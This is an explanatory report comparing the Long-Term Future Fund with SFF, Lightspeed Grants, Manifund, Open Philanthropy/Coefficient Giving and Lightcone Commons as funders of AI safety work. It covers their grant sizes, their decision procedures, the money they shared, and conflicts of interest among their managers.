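# The Long-Term Future Fund Compared with Other Funders of AI Safety

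## What did the Long-Term Future Fund pay for that other funders did not?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made grants, most of them small, to people working on risks that could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. It came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and was part of EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds within the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Anyone could donate or apply. Its official scope covered every threat to the long-run future, but in its last years it worked mostly on AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to keep powerful AI systems from causing a catastrophe. The fund opened in 2017 and EA Funds closed it in the summer of 2026. EA Funds' notice, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, directs visitors to a successor.

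Four other funders supported AI safety work during some or all of those years. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By the time of the renaming, it had helped them give away over $4 billion across all causes, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on which grants to make. In *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, SFF calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that it organises applications and evaluation while donors decide where their own money goes.

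Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, ran Lightspeed Grants as a single round in 2023, with Tallinn as the main funder. Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money, has a regranting programme that gives chosen individuals a budget to make grants at their own discretion.

| Funder | Whose money | Who ran it | Whom it would fund | Typical grant | Years and status |
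|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF | Donors large and small | Part-time managers at EA Funds | Individuals, new projects, organisations | Median about $33,000 | 2017–2026, closed |
| SFF | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | SFF, with invited evaluators | Charities, projects with a charity as sponsor, some companies | Median about $240,000 (2025) | Since 2019, active |
| Lightspeed Grants | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | Lightcone Infrastructure | Individuals, nonprofits, projects without a sponsor | Median about $55,000 | One round, 2023 |
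| Manifund regranting | Donors not named in its grant record | Manifund and its regrantors | Whomever a regrantor picks | Average about $15,400 | Since 2023, active |
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | Salaried staff | Mostly organisations; individuals through separate programmes | Hundreds of thousands of dollars to many millions | AI safety since 2015, active |

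### What a grant bought

Over its lifetime the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. One of the fund's managers, quoting from memory, put the median grant at about $33,000 and the average at about $40,000. Published totals give similar averages. The lifetime figures come to a little over $42,000 a grant, and Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, in the fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, counted 327 grants and $12.16 million paid, or about $37,000 each. Those sixteen months account for roughly a third of all the money the LTFF gave out, so the fund was much busier at its peak than its nine-year total suggests.

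The LTFF's median grant of $33,000 mostly paid for somebody's time. The managers assumed a stipend of about $100,000 a year, so the median grant supported one person for four months. That person might be an independent researcher finishing a paper, or a software engineer who had left a job to retrain. Many were recent trainees of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with an experienced mentor. By late 2024, more than two thirds of a typical MATS cohort were applying to the LTFF for money to continue their research while they looked for a permanent job.

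Other grants paid for first attempts at projects. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants* (2023), Habryka, who had worked on grantmaking for both the LTFF and SFF, lists awards by the two funds that he thought especially good. They include $23,544 for twelve more episodes of a podcast on AI risk, $72,000 for a research retreat and $82,000 for a year of making explanatory videos. EA Funds argued for small grants in 2026, writing that a first grant of $25,000 is "often the difference between a pilot running or not".

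The managers never claimed to study such grants closely. The manager who supplied the median and average figures told donors not to expect the rigour of GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose average grant exceeds $5 million, from a fund whose grants were over a hundred times smaller. LTFF grants were seed money, given in the hope that Open Philanthropy, another foundation or eventually a government would take over whatever proved worth expanding. On that theory, the fund's value depends on whether it reached people whom bigger funders would have missed or reached later.

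### The fund's case for itself

In late 2024 one of the fund's managers argued that it reached people whom other funders did not. In the manager's account, Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to run from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars into the low millions, so a person or small group who needed less would not get funded there. Manifund let anyone post a proposal, but nobody could promise that a donor would evaluate it, and applicants could not explain private circumstances because every proposal was public. Occasional government and company programmes, such as the UK AI Security Institute's grants or OpenAI's fast grants, tended to disappear and often had large minimum grant sizes. A new programme at Schmidt Futures, another philanthropic organisation, explicitly excluded research on catastrophic risks.

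The manager also credited the LTFF with some strengths that are harder to check. It would read any proposal with a plausible case for mattering to the long-term future, however odd, and it accepted more risk to its reputation than most funders did. It was also somewhat independent of the AI companies. The manager thought that filling this role properly took well over $1 million a year, which pays for about ten person-years of work.

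The fund's manager conceded, without being asked, that introductory courses and mentoring programmes had begun to do much of what the LTFF's career grants used to do. The fund expected to support fewer beginners and more people who were in mid-career or had just finished training.

The argument does not discuss SFF, a large gap that its author acknowledged. It also does not mention Lightspeed, which had distributed its money barely a year before. These two funders would be the most useful to include in the comparison, because both drew applicants from the same community and published full lists of their recommendations.

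### What the others funded

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, above the forecast of $10–20 million (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). That is nearly as much as the LTFF gave in nine years, although about $9.7 million of it depended on recipients raising matching money elsewhere. SFF planned to distribute $20–40 million in 2026 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026).

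SFF's awards mostly support the LTFF's account. They ranged from $15,950, for a futures-research group called the Millennium Project, to $2,035,000, for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Only five of the 88 awards were under $50,000, and the median was about $240,000, seven times the LTFF's. SFF did back individuals, awarding $258,000 to John Wentworth, $230,000 to David Lorell and $202,000 to James Payor for their own research. But each of them needed a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the money on a project's behalf, and awards of that size suit researchers with a body of work more than someone hoping to find out over four months whether they are any good at research. The *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) described SFF's grants as being for existing charities, and directed smaller projects without a host institution to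 a sister programme.

Lightspeed is much stronger evidence that the LTFF was not the only funder of its kind, since most of Lightspeed's awards could easily have come from the LTFF. It invited requests from $5,000 to $5 million, accepted individuals, and found a sponsor for projects that lacked one. The full list of its awards, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published alongside its own, has 95 entries worth $9.62 million. Two of them are for $1,000 and the largest is for $493,000. The median is about $55,000, and 38 entries are for $40,000 or less. Many are listed under one person's surname with a few words of description, such as "Hu Alignment Upskilling" ($10,600) and "Krachun AI Safety Research" ($9,900).

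The same list shows that other funders also supported odd or awkward projects. Lightspeed gave $88,900 to a movement for a moratorium on AI, $20,000 to the protest group PauseAI, and $60,000 for a study of vegan nutrition. Manifund's regrantors have since put $10,000 into an AI safety musical and $100,000 into a feature film about humanity's gradual loss of control. The LTFF was perhaps bolder than Open Philanthropy, but it was not unusually bold for a small funder.

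Lightspeed stopped after one round, in which it spent about as much as the LTFF had been spending in a year at its 2022–23 pace. A person who decided to change careers in the spring of 2024 could not apply. In that respect the manager's complaint about short-lived programmes was fair, and it applied to the funder most similar to the LTFF.

Manifund has lasted longer, and its grants are more like the LTFF's than the LTFF's case for itself suggested. By mid-2026 its regranting programme had paid out $5.1 million in 331 grants, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The median grant in the year from April 2025 was only about $6,500, enough to support one person for a little over three weeks at the LTFF's usual rate. But recipients often got more than that, because several regrantors often fund the same project. The 201 funded projects received an average of about $25,000 each, not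 far below the LTFF's median. Some of the larger grants closely resembled the LTFF's, such as $32,000 for a three-month transition into AI safety research and $38,000 for "General Career Support".

The manager's objection to Manifund still partly holds. Fourteen people made all 146 of that year's grants, and a proposal that interested none of them got no money and quite possibly was never read. Regrantors also favored established names. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five of them, close to a fifth of the year's money. Some regrantors look for people to fund, and one wrote that they had asked Forethought to apply. An applicant with no connections had worse odds there than at a fund whose managers had promised to read the applications they received.

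### Open Philanthropy's small grants

Open Philanthropy's main AI safety programme did not pay individuals to change careers, but other parts of the organisation had done so for years. A reader asked the LTFF's manager at the time why the fund did not leave most of that work to Open Philanthropy.

Coefficient Giving still runs *Career development and transition funding*, which pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and periods of exploration for people in any country and at any career stage. Applicants can submit a proposal of up to 250 words at any time of year, and staff aim to answer within six weeks. One past recipient, Bryce Cai, received three to six months of living costs to move into AI safety and ended up working at a biosecurity organisation. The overlap with the LTFF goes back to at least early 2020, when the lawyer Cecil Abungu received a first grant for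 a year of immersion in AI governance.

Open Philanthropy's *Support for Career Development and Transitions* records that the programme gave out $6,759,767 between 2022 and 2024. *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* (2021) records about $1.77 million in similar support for people at the start of their careers, and *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* (2022) records another $4.83 million the next year. For comparison, the LTFF paid out $12.16 million for all purposes in the sixteen months to April 2023, so Open Philanthropy may well have spent more than the LTFF on career changes. Open Philanthropy also ran a two-year fellowship, since closed, for a small group of early-career people, and an open call for events and courses to which individuals could apply.

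Open Philanthropy's career grants are an investment in the applicant, who has to explain how the activity leads to a useful career. The LTFF would also pay for the work itself, such as four months of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside an AI model) by someone who could already do it and had no employer. In practice the two kinds of grant overlap, since one of Coefficient Giving's examples of a fundable applicant is a physicist who spends six months on a machine-learning curriculum and interpretability projects. But a researcher two years past that stage who only wants to continue has a weak claim on a career-development grant, as do two people with an idea for an organisation and no legal entity.

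### What was left over

The LTFF's outgoing lead wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that there were few other funders of AI safety in 2017, but that others had since built high-volume programmes for technical research, career transitions, policy and training for newcomers. The lead most wanted to preserve a well-known place where individuals with a promising early-stage project could apply at any time without an introduction.

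The LTFF seems to have been the only funder that, year after year, paid unaffiliated individuals a few months' salary for research and let them apply at any time. Lightspeed made the same kind of grant for as long as it lasted, and Manifund's regrantors would do so if they happened to notice the person. Open Philanthropy took applications all year from people who were changing direction. SFF also takes applications on a rolling basis, but makes grants to organisations or through a sponsor. The people who depended on the LTFF's combination were independent researchers between training and a job, and prospective founders who did not yet have a project to launch. The fund often featured career transitions prominently in its case for itself, but they were the part of its work that overlapped most with other funders'.

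The grants that other funders leave to the LTFF add up to little money, and the growth of Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has done little to cover them. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, ten times what the LTFF gave in its lifetime. Its largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new nonprofit for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The grant consists of $108 million outright and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

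Coefficient Giving says that a shortage of staff time is the main thing keeping it from doing more. It would have to make about 30,000 grants of the LTFF's median size to spend $1 billion. An organisation short of grantmakers will sensibly have them concentrate on the largest proposals it believes in, so a stranger asking for $33,000 has to apply elsewhere. Grants to individuals are also legally troublesome, according to the LTFF's outgoing lead, who made them for years. *Find Funding Fast* quotes the team behind a new public listing of projects that need money, who also think that smaller AI safety grants get the least attention from existing funders. The team has a platform to promote, and EA Funds had a successor to raise money for when it made the same point, but the number of small grants a large funder would have to make supports their claim.

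## How did each funder decide?

Suppose a researcher who has just finished a training programme and has no employer asks each funder for $40,000 to study the inner workings of language models for six months. The sum is close to the LTFF's median grant. The researcher's chances depend a good deal on how many people have to support the proposal.

### The LTFF's average score

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers were part-time volunteers with other jobs in the field. In December 2020 the fund listed five, including Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, Adam Gleave, a machine-learning researcher, and Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong. In the early years they worked in rounds. For the first round of 2019, according to the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), the managers voted independently and tried to reach consensus through discussion, then sent their list to CEA, which ran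 its own checks before any grants were paid.

By 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers worked more on their own. Asya Bergal, one of the managers, described a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". An initial screening removed proposals that were out of scope or clearly too weak, about 40% of the total. According to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), one manager, called the principal investigator, then weighed each remaining application's benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their scores. If the average exceeded a threshold, the fund approved the grant.

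Under this rule, a weakly positive score from one manager could lead to a rejection. If the principal investigator gave an application +4 and one other manager gave it +1, the average would be 2.5. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, so the application would have been funded before then. By August 2023, donations had fallen, applications had improved and the threshold was 2.9, so the same scores would have led to a rejection. The managers mostly used scores to estimate whether a grant would meet the threshold, not to measure its value, and they scored less precisely when the answer was obvious.

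To show donors what their money would buy, the managers also wrote fictional grants that combined features of real applications, and ranked them by how much the fund would have to raise before it made each one. Even with only $100,000 to spend in half a year, the fund would still have given $40,000 for a four-month fellowship for a senior contractor at a leading AI safety institution. It would have given the same amount to a junior software engineer to continue alignment research for six months only if it had about $10 million, which implied a lower bar than the LTFF ever set. The fund approved 263 of the 878 real applications it received in the year to March 2023, or 30%.

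One manager described a common borderline applicant who sounds a lot like the imagined researcher. The applicant is a student or recent graduate of a selective university whose mentor is excited about a project that doesn't interest the fund's managers. Evidence of unusual talent or dedication helped, and signs of dishonesty or recklessness hurt. The manager guessed that the typical such application fell just above the old bar of 2.0 and a bit below 2.5.

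In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more disguised cases that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. They included $60,000 for six months of independent research on deception in language models, $40,000 for an eight-month study of coalitions in AI governance, and $6,000 for someone with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs. Most of the people described had published research or built up an organisation, which makes them stronger candidates than the graduates in the borderline cases from 2023. The fund did not say which cases it had accepted. Donors could still see what an extra donation would support, since it would pay for more projects of about this quality, but applicants could not learn from the list why the fund had accepted or rejected a case.

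The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, which is closely related to the LTFF, scored applications in nearly the same way. According to the fund's *Our grantmaking process*, a grant that passes the vote must still pass due diligence by other reviewers.

### Programme staff and regrantors

Salaried programme staff at Open Philanthropy usually found grants through their own research, and they still do under its new name, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking money. The staff also publish requests for proposals, which describe work they want to support and invite people to apply to do it. The researcher would have to propose work that fits one of these requests or apply to the career-development programme, which aims to reply within six weeks.

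The digest counts about 70 staff on AI safety and 226 published grants in 2025, or roughly three grants per person. That leaves staff time for long investigations of large proposals. According to a reply in the Long-Term Future Fund's (2023) Q&A for donors, Open Philanthropy was not set up to take on the LTFF's volume of grants as well.

On Manifund, the researcher posts a public proposal and needs only one regrantor to approve it. The money can arrive within days, and regrantors often explain their decisions publicly. Manifund's fundraising page for Lighthaven, an event venue in Berkeley, lists $25,000 from Marius Hobbhahn, about half of his remaining regranting budget. Hobbhahn said he had meant the budget for individuals who study scheming, which is when an AI system pursues hidden goals. A regrantor's freedom could therefore leave less money for the imagined researcher, even when the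 regrantor had set out to fund similar researchers.

### The S-Process, step by step

SFF's method for combining several people's opinions is called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes it roughly as follows:

1. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good a further dollar would do at each level of funding. This is the applicant's marginal value function.
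2. An algorithm takes the evaluators in turn and allocates a little of each one's budget at a time. Each amount goes wherever that evaluator's curves put the highest value on the next dollar.
3. The evaluators look at the result, vote on which topics to discuss, argue, and redraw their curves. They can keep doing this until the end of the last meeting.
4. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators themselves, which determine how much money each one directs, and can adjust the final amounts.

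Suppose one evaluator values each dollar of the researcher's $40,000 at 5 points, each dollar of the first $200,000 for a research group at 8, and each dollar of the group's next $200,000 at 3. Leaving other evaluators aside, the algorithm gives the group $200,000, then gives the researcher all $40,000, then returns to the group. If the evaluator's budget is under $200,000, the researcher gets nothing from this evaluator. Another evaluator who thinks the research is worthless contributes nothing, but does not lower a shared score as they would at the LTFF.

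The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) acknowledges that the design generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over projects that everyone likes. (Recommender is its word for an evaluator.) The effect can be seen in its 2025 round, when SFF added a simulated evaluator whose curves were the average of everybody else's. The simulated evaluator funded only 31 of the 88 projects that received awards, and about 42% of its $3.58 million went to three organisations: FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. It gave nothing to PIBBSS, a research organisation for which SFF recommended $1,014,000, nearly all of it from the three evaluators on one of the round's three panels. The simulated evaluator would have funded more projects with a larger budget, so these figures somewhat overstate the contrast. The LTFF's scoring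 rule was closer to this averaging than to SFF's practice of favouring projects that excite individual evaluators.

No evaluator can stop a grant, but those who object can have SFF mark their disapproval with an asterisk in the published list. In 2025, the company Ovelle Bio received $667,000 with two asterisks beside its name. The donor makes the final decision. In 2023, Jaan Tallinn gave $1 million to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round had finished, and the S-Process then recommended $223,000.

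Speculation grants exist because this process takes months. Each "Speculator" typically has $400,000 to give away and decides alone, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. A grant could come within a week of the request, but SFF sets no deadline. The Speculators are volunteers, and people can apply to them at any time of year, according to the fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*.

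SFF counts the early "speculation grant" against the final award. John Wentworth was awarded $258,000 in 2025, of which he had already been promised $200,000. If the speculation grant is larger than the award, the recipient keeps the difference. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, had a speculation grant of $235,000 when the evaluators settled on $85,000.

Applications also enter the round mainly through the Speculators. In 2025 a Speculator's approval guaranteed that the evaluators could consider an application. Evaluators can now admit other applications if they evaluate those themselves. After finding a charity to act as sponsor, the researcher would normally need an enthusiastic Speculator and then an enthusiastic evaluator.

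### Lightspeed, and how the LTFF rated itself in 2023

Lightspeed kept the S-Process and tried to make it quicker and easier for applicants. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, it promised a form that took one or two hours and a reply within 60 days. Applicants in a hurry could ask for a "venture grant" and hear back within 14 days. SFF's Speculators would make those grants from their existing budgets.

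Lightspeed also used refunds to prevent double-funding. Each of its five or so evaluators began by spending a budget as if nobody else were taking part. If four of them each gave the researcher the full $40,000, the algorithm charged each one $10,000 and returned $30,000 to spend on the next project in line. It repeated this until almost nothing was left to refund. Habryka wanted to end what he called "donor-chicken", where each donor waits to see whether another will pay first.

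Habryka said in a reply to *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?* that running the round took $20,000 for each of five evaluators, plus about eight months of staff time.

In September 2023, a reader asked how the LTFF compared with other funders. One of its managers warned that the comparison was not rigorous, but guessed that the grants that only just cleared the LTFF's bar did at least as much good per dollar as those of any other sizeable funder concerned with the long-term future. The fund had tried to match Open Philanthropy's bar in 2021 and 2022, and a shortage of money in 2023 had since raised its bar. The manager thought it was too soon to judge Manifund or Lightspeed, whose round was still recent.

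The manager was more critical of SFF, and thought it made more bad grants than the LTFF without making more outstanding ones. SFF's process lets a single enthusiast get a project funded, so one would expect some grants that most people dislike. Finding out whether SFF also funds more big successes would take careful follow-up of old grants, and the manager admitted that funders in effective altruism hadn't done enough of that.

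The manager rated the LTFF average or better on money moved per hour of a grantmaker's time, but poor on its treatment of applicants. Many people had complained on the EA Forum, a discussion site, about scant feedback, and the manager agreed with them. The fund was slow to reply, rarely told rejected applicants why, and gave successful ones little more feedback. Manifund probably did better. The manager also credited SFF with changing its evaluators regularly, which made it harder for applicants to tailor proposals to the evaluators' known tastes. The LTFF's published explanations probably made such tailoring easier, which the manager called a deliberate trade-off for openness.

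### Lightcone Commons

SFF also had trouble with applicants by 2026. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), an evaluator from that year's round complained of an exceptionally long form and a five-month wait between the deadline and the funding decisions. Evaluators had been told to expect 30 hours of work but needed far more. One task allowed an hour to rate 150 to 200 applications, or about twenty seconds each. The evaluator did not recall reading any application in full.

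SFF's organisers replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200 proposals, and that Speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May alone. They also feared that a shorter form would bring in more careless applications. Mowshowitz (2026), who had been an SFF evaluator four times, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he still liked the process overall but found the specific criticisms valid. He thought nobody could keep so many applications in mind at once.

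Habryka opened Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to run the S-Process for many donors together. Each funder lists projects, or evaluators to follow, in order of priority. Funders who want the same project share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round.

Suppose funder A has $10 million in the round and funder B has $5 million. A wants a project to have up to $100,000, and B wants it to have up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so A pays $66,667 and B pays $33,333. B then pays the last $50,000 alone, for a total of $83,333. The smaller funder pays more because it wants the project to be bigger. If both wanted the project to have exactly $40,000, A would pay $26,667 and B would pay $13,333.

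On top of the grants, Lightcone Commons charges funders 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators, a total of $7,500 on a $150,000 project. It reduces the fees for very large donors.

The rules that Lightcone Commons published at its launch, compared with SFF's recent practice, differ mainly in these ways:

| | SFF | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | One round a year | A round every three months |
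| Wait after the deadline | About five months | About two months in the first round |
| Entry to the round | A Speculator's approval, or an evaluator's choice | Open to every application |
| What evaluators must read | Skim every application and assess at least 50 | Whatever they choose |
| Meetings between evaluators | Required | Optional |
| Special tracks | Yes | None |
| Matching pledges | The algorithm gives them a boost | Evaluators weigh them like other evidence |
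| Individuals | Must find a sponsor | The platform can act as sponsor |

Funders and evaluators cannot block one another's grants. Habryka can refuse to send a payment through Lightcone's legal entities, but the funder may still pay the recipient directly. At the end of a round, every funder must approve its final list, and one that fails to pay within two months may never take part again.

The researcher would answer four questions and could keep editing the application afterwards. Staff read each application as it arrives and rate it from one to five stars. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, funders, evaluators and direct grantors can see applications by default, and evaluators may publish their rankings, so an applicant might learn how one ranked the project.

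Direct grantors do the job of SFF's Speculators. One of them could give the researcher $10,000 immediately. If the researcher were later awarded the full $40,000 in the round, $10,000 of it would refill the grantor's budget and the other $30,000 would go to the researcher. Habryka expected few direct grants in the first round, but wanted most successful applicants in later rounds to have some money within two weeks of applying.

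The evaluators' fee gives them less reason to consider a request for $40,000 than a larger one. An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000 whether the money goes to one organisation or to 25 individuals, but 25 applications take much longer to read. SFF required every evaluator to at least skim every application, which was tiresome for them but gave small requests some protection. At Lightcone Commons, that protection depends on the screening staff.

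## How much did the funders share money, applicants and people?

SFF and Lightspeed used different evaluators, but Jaan Tallinn was the largest donor to both. The two ran at the same time in the second half of 2023, and SFF announced their grants in a single list at Tallinn's request. According to SFF, they recommended $18.78 million in total, of which $9.62 million was Lightspeed's. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, was the other named donor and gave about $1.5 million to four organisations.

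Many people had applied to both programmes, so Tallinn risked paying twice for the same work. To prevent this, Lightspeed settled its amounts first, and SFF took those amounts into account in its own round. Eleven of Lightspeed's 95 awards went to recipients that SFF also supported. Those recipients received about $2.2 million from Lightspeed and about $5.1 million from SFF, more than half of what SFF recommended that round. The overlap was therefore mostly among established organisations, and the individuals and tiny projects that filled Lightspeed's list hardly appear in SFF's.

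Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, was to get $277,169 through Lightspeed and $605,331 through SFF. Timaeus, which studies how neural networks change during training, was to get $29,400 through Lightspeed and $426,000 through SFF. Adding the two amounts can give the wrong total, though. Lightspeed recommended $297,818 for the main MATS training programme and SFF recommended $48,000, but MATS already had a speculation grant of $885,000, which replaced both.

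The LTFF, another of the eleven, was to receive $197,659 through Lightspeed and $564,000 through SFF, together enough for about 23 grants of its median size. A researcher whom both programmes had turned down could still receive Tallinn's money through the LTFF, although the LTFF's managers would have made that decision.

According to the LTFF's *May 2021* (2021) payout report, the fund applied to SFF for $1–1.5 million in the spring of 2021 and expected to spend $3–8 million that year.

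### Open Philanthropy's match

According to EA Funds, Open Philanthropy also covered a substantial share of the LTFF's budget and all of EA Funds' operating costs in the year to mid-2023, though most of the LTFF's money still came from other donors. calebp, the head of EA Funds, told a reader that those operating costs were about $700,000 a year for all four of its funds.

That summer the two organisations announced that they would separate. The FTX Future Fund, a large foundation financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, had shut down some months earlier, and both sides had become keener to have a grantmaker visibly independent of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a match. For six months it would add $2 to every $1 that others gave the LTFF, up to $3.5 million, so donors had to give $1.75 million to get the full match. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund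 that supports the effective altruism community, got the same terms.

Open Philanthropy would not match money from anyone who gave the two funds a combined total of more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Tallinn's share of the joint SFF and Lightspeed round alone was nearly $20 million, so Tallinn's gifts to the LTFF probably did not qualify for matching. Claire Zabel, the Open Philanthropy programme officer who explained the terms, feared that matching such large donors would make the funds more dependent on them.

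EA Funds had expected the LTFF to raise about $120,000 a month without a special effort, or $360,000 with the match, although the LTFF could have spent $1 million a month on grants it thought worth making. Donors gave much more than expected. They had used up the LTFF's whole match by 21 December 2023, when the Infrastructure Fund had drawn only $1.3 million of its own match, according to an update in the comments under *EA Funds organisational update*. Donations and the match must have brought the LTFF at least $5.25 million in about five months, roughly the rate it had asked for.

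Zabel wrote that Open Philanthropy would probably have spent the $3.5 million on other grants for the long-term future, so the field as a whole did not gain that amount. In effect, every $1 a donor gave under the match moved another $2 from Open Philanthropy's grantmakers to the LTFF's.

The separation was also incomplete. In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended another $602,000 for EA Funds' operating expenses, mainly salaries for operations and grant logistics staff (Open Philanthropy, *EA Funds Operating Expenses 2025*, 2025).

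### Grantees in common

Several people and groups that the LTFF supported in the spring of 2021 later received money from SFF or Lightspeed:

| Recipient | LTFF grant, spring 2021 | Later award |
|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth, alignment researcher | $35,000 | $258,000 from SFF, 2025 |
| Legal Priorities Project | $135,000 | $302,900 from Lightspeed, 2023 |
| Rethink Priorities | $70,000 | $451,000 from SFF for two of its teams, 2023 |
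| Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk | $5,280 | $2,200 from Lightspeed, 2023 |

In each case the LTFF paid first, and for Wentworth the later award was seven times larger. We would expect this pattern if the LTFF gave seed money and other funders took over what worked, but it is weak evidence that the LTFF's grants led to the later awards.

Four of the LTFF's six managers gave Wentworth's application the highest possible score, and the fund's report said that Wentworth's work had already influenced leading AI safety researchers. Such a strong applicant would probably have found money elsewhere, perhaps a few months later. Adam Gleave, one of the managers, made a similar point about the fund's grants to doctoral students, most of whom could get money from other sources. Gleave expected that these grants had usually let students enter a programme sooner without changing the long-run course of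 their careers.

The later awards were also not fully independent judgements. Oliver Habryka was an LTFF manager when it supported the Legal Priorities Project and Filan's podcast in 2021, and ran Lightspeed when it supported them again in 2023. Lightspeed had about five evaluators, chosen together with its donors, so Habryka may not have been responsible for the repeat grants. But they are weaker evidence than grants from an unconnected funder would have been. Working backwards from successful organisations also leaves out everyone the LTFF paid who never appeared on another funder's list.

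The order of payment shows that the LTFF was willing to pay these recipients by a certain date. Learning whether its grants changed what they did would require comparing the recipients with similar applicants the fund narrowly rejected.

### People with two roles

The overlap in staff goes back to the LTFF's first manager, Nick Beckstead, who also worked at Open Philanthropy. Beckstead was meant to use the LTFF for grants that Open Philanthropy could not make, but there were fewer of these than expected, according to the statement in CEA's *EA Funds* announcing Beckstead's departure. This history is awkward for a fund whose main argument was that it reached people Open Philanthropy missed, although the later LTFF made many more small grants than Beckstead did.

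Four later managers had roles that connected the LTFF with other funders or with large recipients:

| Person | At the LTFF | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | Manager in 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2026 | Head of Lightcone Infrastructure, which ran Lightspeed in 2023 and opened Lightcone Commons in 2026 |
| Asya Bergal | Manager from June 2020, chair from February 2021 to about October 2023 | Open Philanthropy staff from April 2021 |
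| Adam Gleave | Manager in 2020 and 2021 | Later head of FAR AI, a research nonprofit |
| Caleb Parikh | Head of the fund in 2026 | Managing director of the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund in 2026 |

For about two and a half years, Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund while also working at Open Philanthropy, which donated to the fund. Bergal's supervisor at Open Philanthropy, Zabel, also sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that legally housed EA Funds, and regularly advised the head of EA Funds.

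Open Philanthropy does not seem to have used this position to give orders. EA Funds wrote that Open Philanthropy as a whole could see little of what the LTFF did and attached few restrictions to its grants. Its influence was subtler, in that several fund managers thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either the head of EA Funds or Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker considered necessary.

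Habryka's roles connected the LTFF with Tallinn's money. He was running Lightspeed and helping to manage the LTFF when Lightspeed recommended its $197,659 for the LTFF. Lightspeed recommended nothing for Lightcone Infrastructure, but SFF recommended $410,000 for Lightcone in the same round. Four of Manifund's regrantors later gave Lightcone another $135,000. One of them, Lauren Mangla, mentioned that she worked at the AI Futures Project, which had been collaborating with Lightcone. Another, Thomas Larsen, attached a note about a conflict of interest.

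FAR AI was one of the largest recipients in the joint 2023 round, with $472,577 from Lightspeed and $404,000 from SFF. Lightspeed gave a further $187,500 to an alignment summit listed under Gleave's name. By September 2025 Open Philanthropy was giving FAR AI $28,675,000 over three years, according to the grant entry reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. Gleave had moved quickly from judging small grants at the LTFF to running an organisation that several large funders wanted to support, though nothing here suggests that his time at the LTFF won FAR AI any money.

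The way the LTFF chose its managers made such ties likely. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says the fund wanted people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it paid for, because full-time grantmakers tend to lose touch with that work. In a small field, those people's colleagues and friends will be among the applicants.

Habryka drafted a conflict-of-interest policy for the fund in early 2020 and posted it for comment as *Request for Feedback*. It supplemented CEA's general policy, which covered a narrower class of conflicts. EA Funds later shared the working version of its own internal rules. A manager who lived with an applicant, or had a close friendship, romantic relationship or close working relationship with one, had to tell the fund's chair and would normally stay out of the discussion and the vote. The manager could still answer colleagues' questions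 and offer an opinion. If the fund could not judge the application without that manager, it would try to send it to another good grantmaker. If that failed, EA Funds preferred an evaluation involving the conflicted manager to no evaluation. Penalties ranged from a warning to removal and the return of the grant money.

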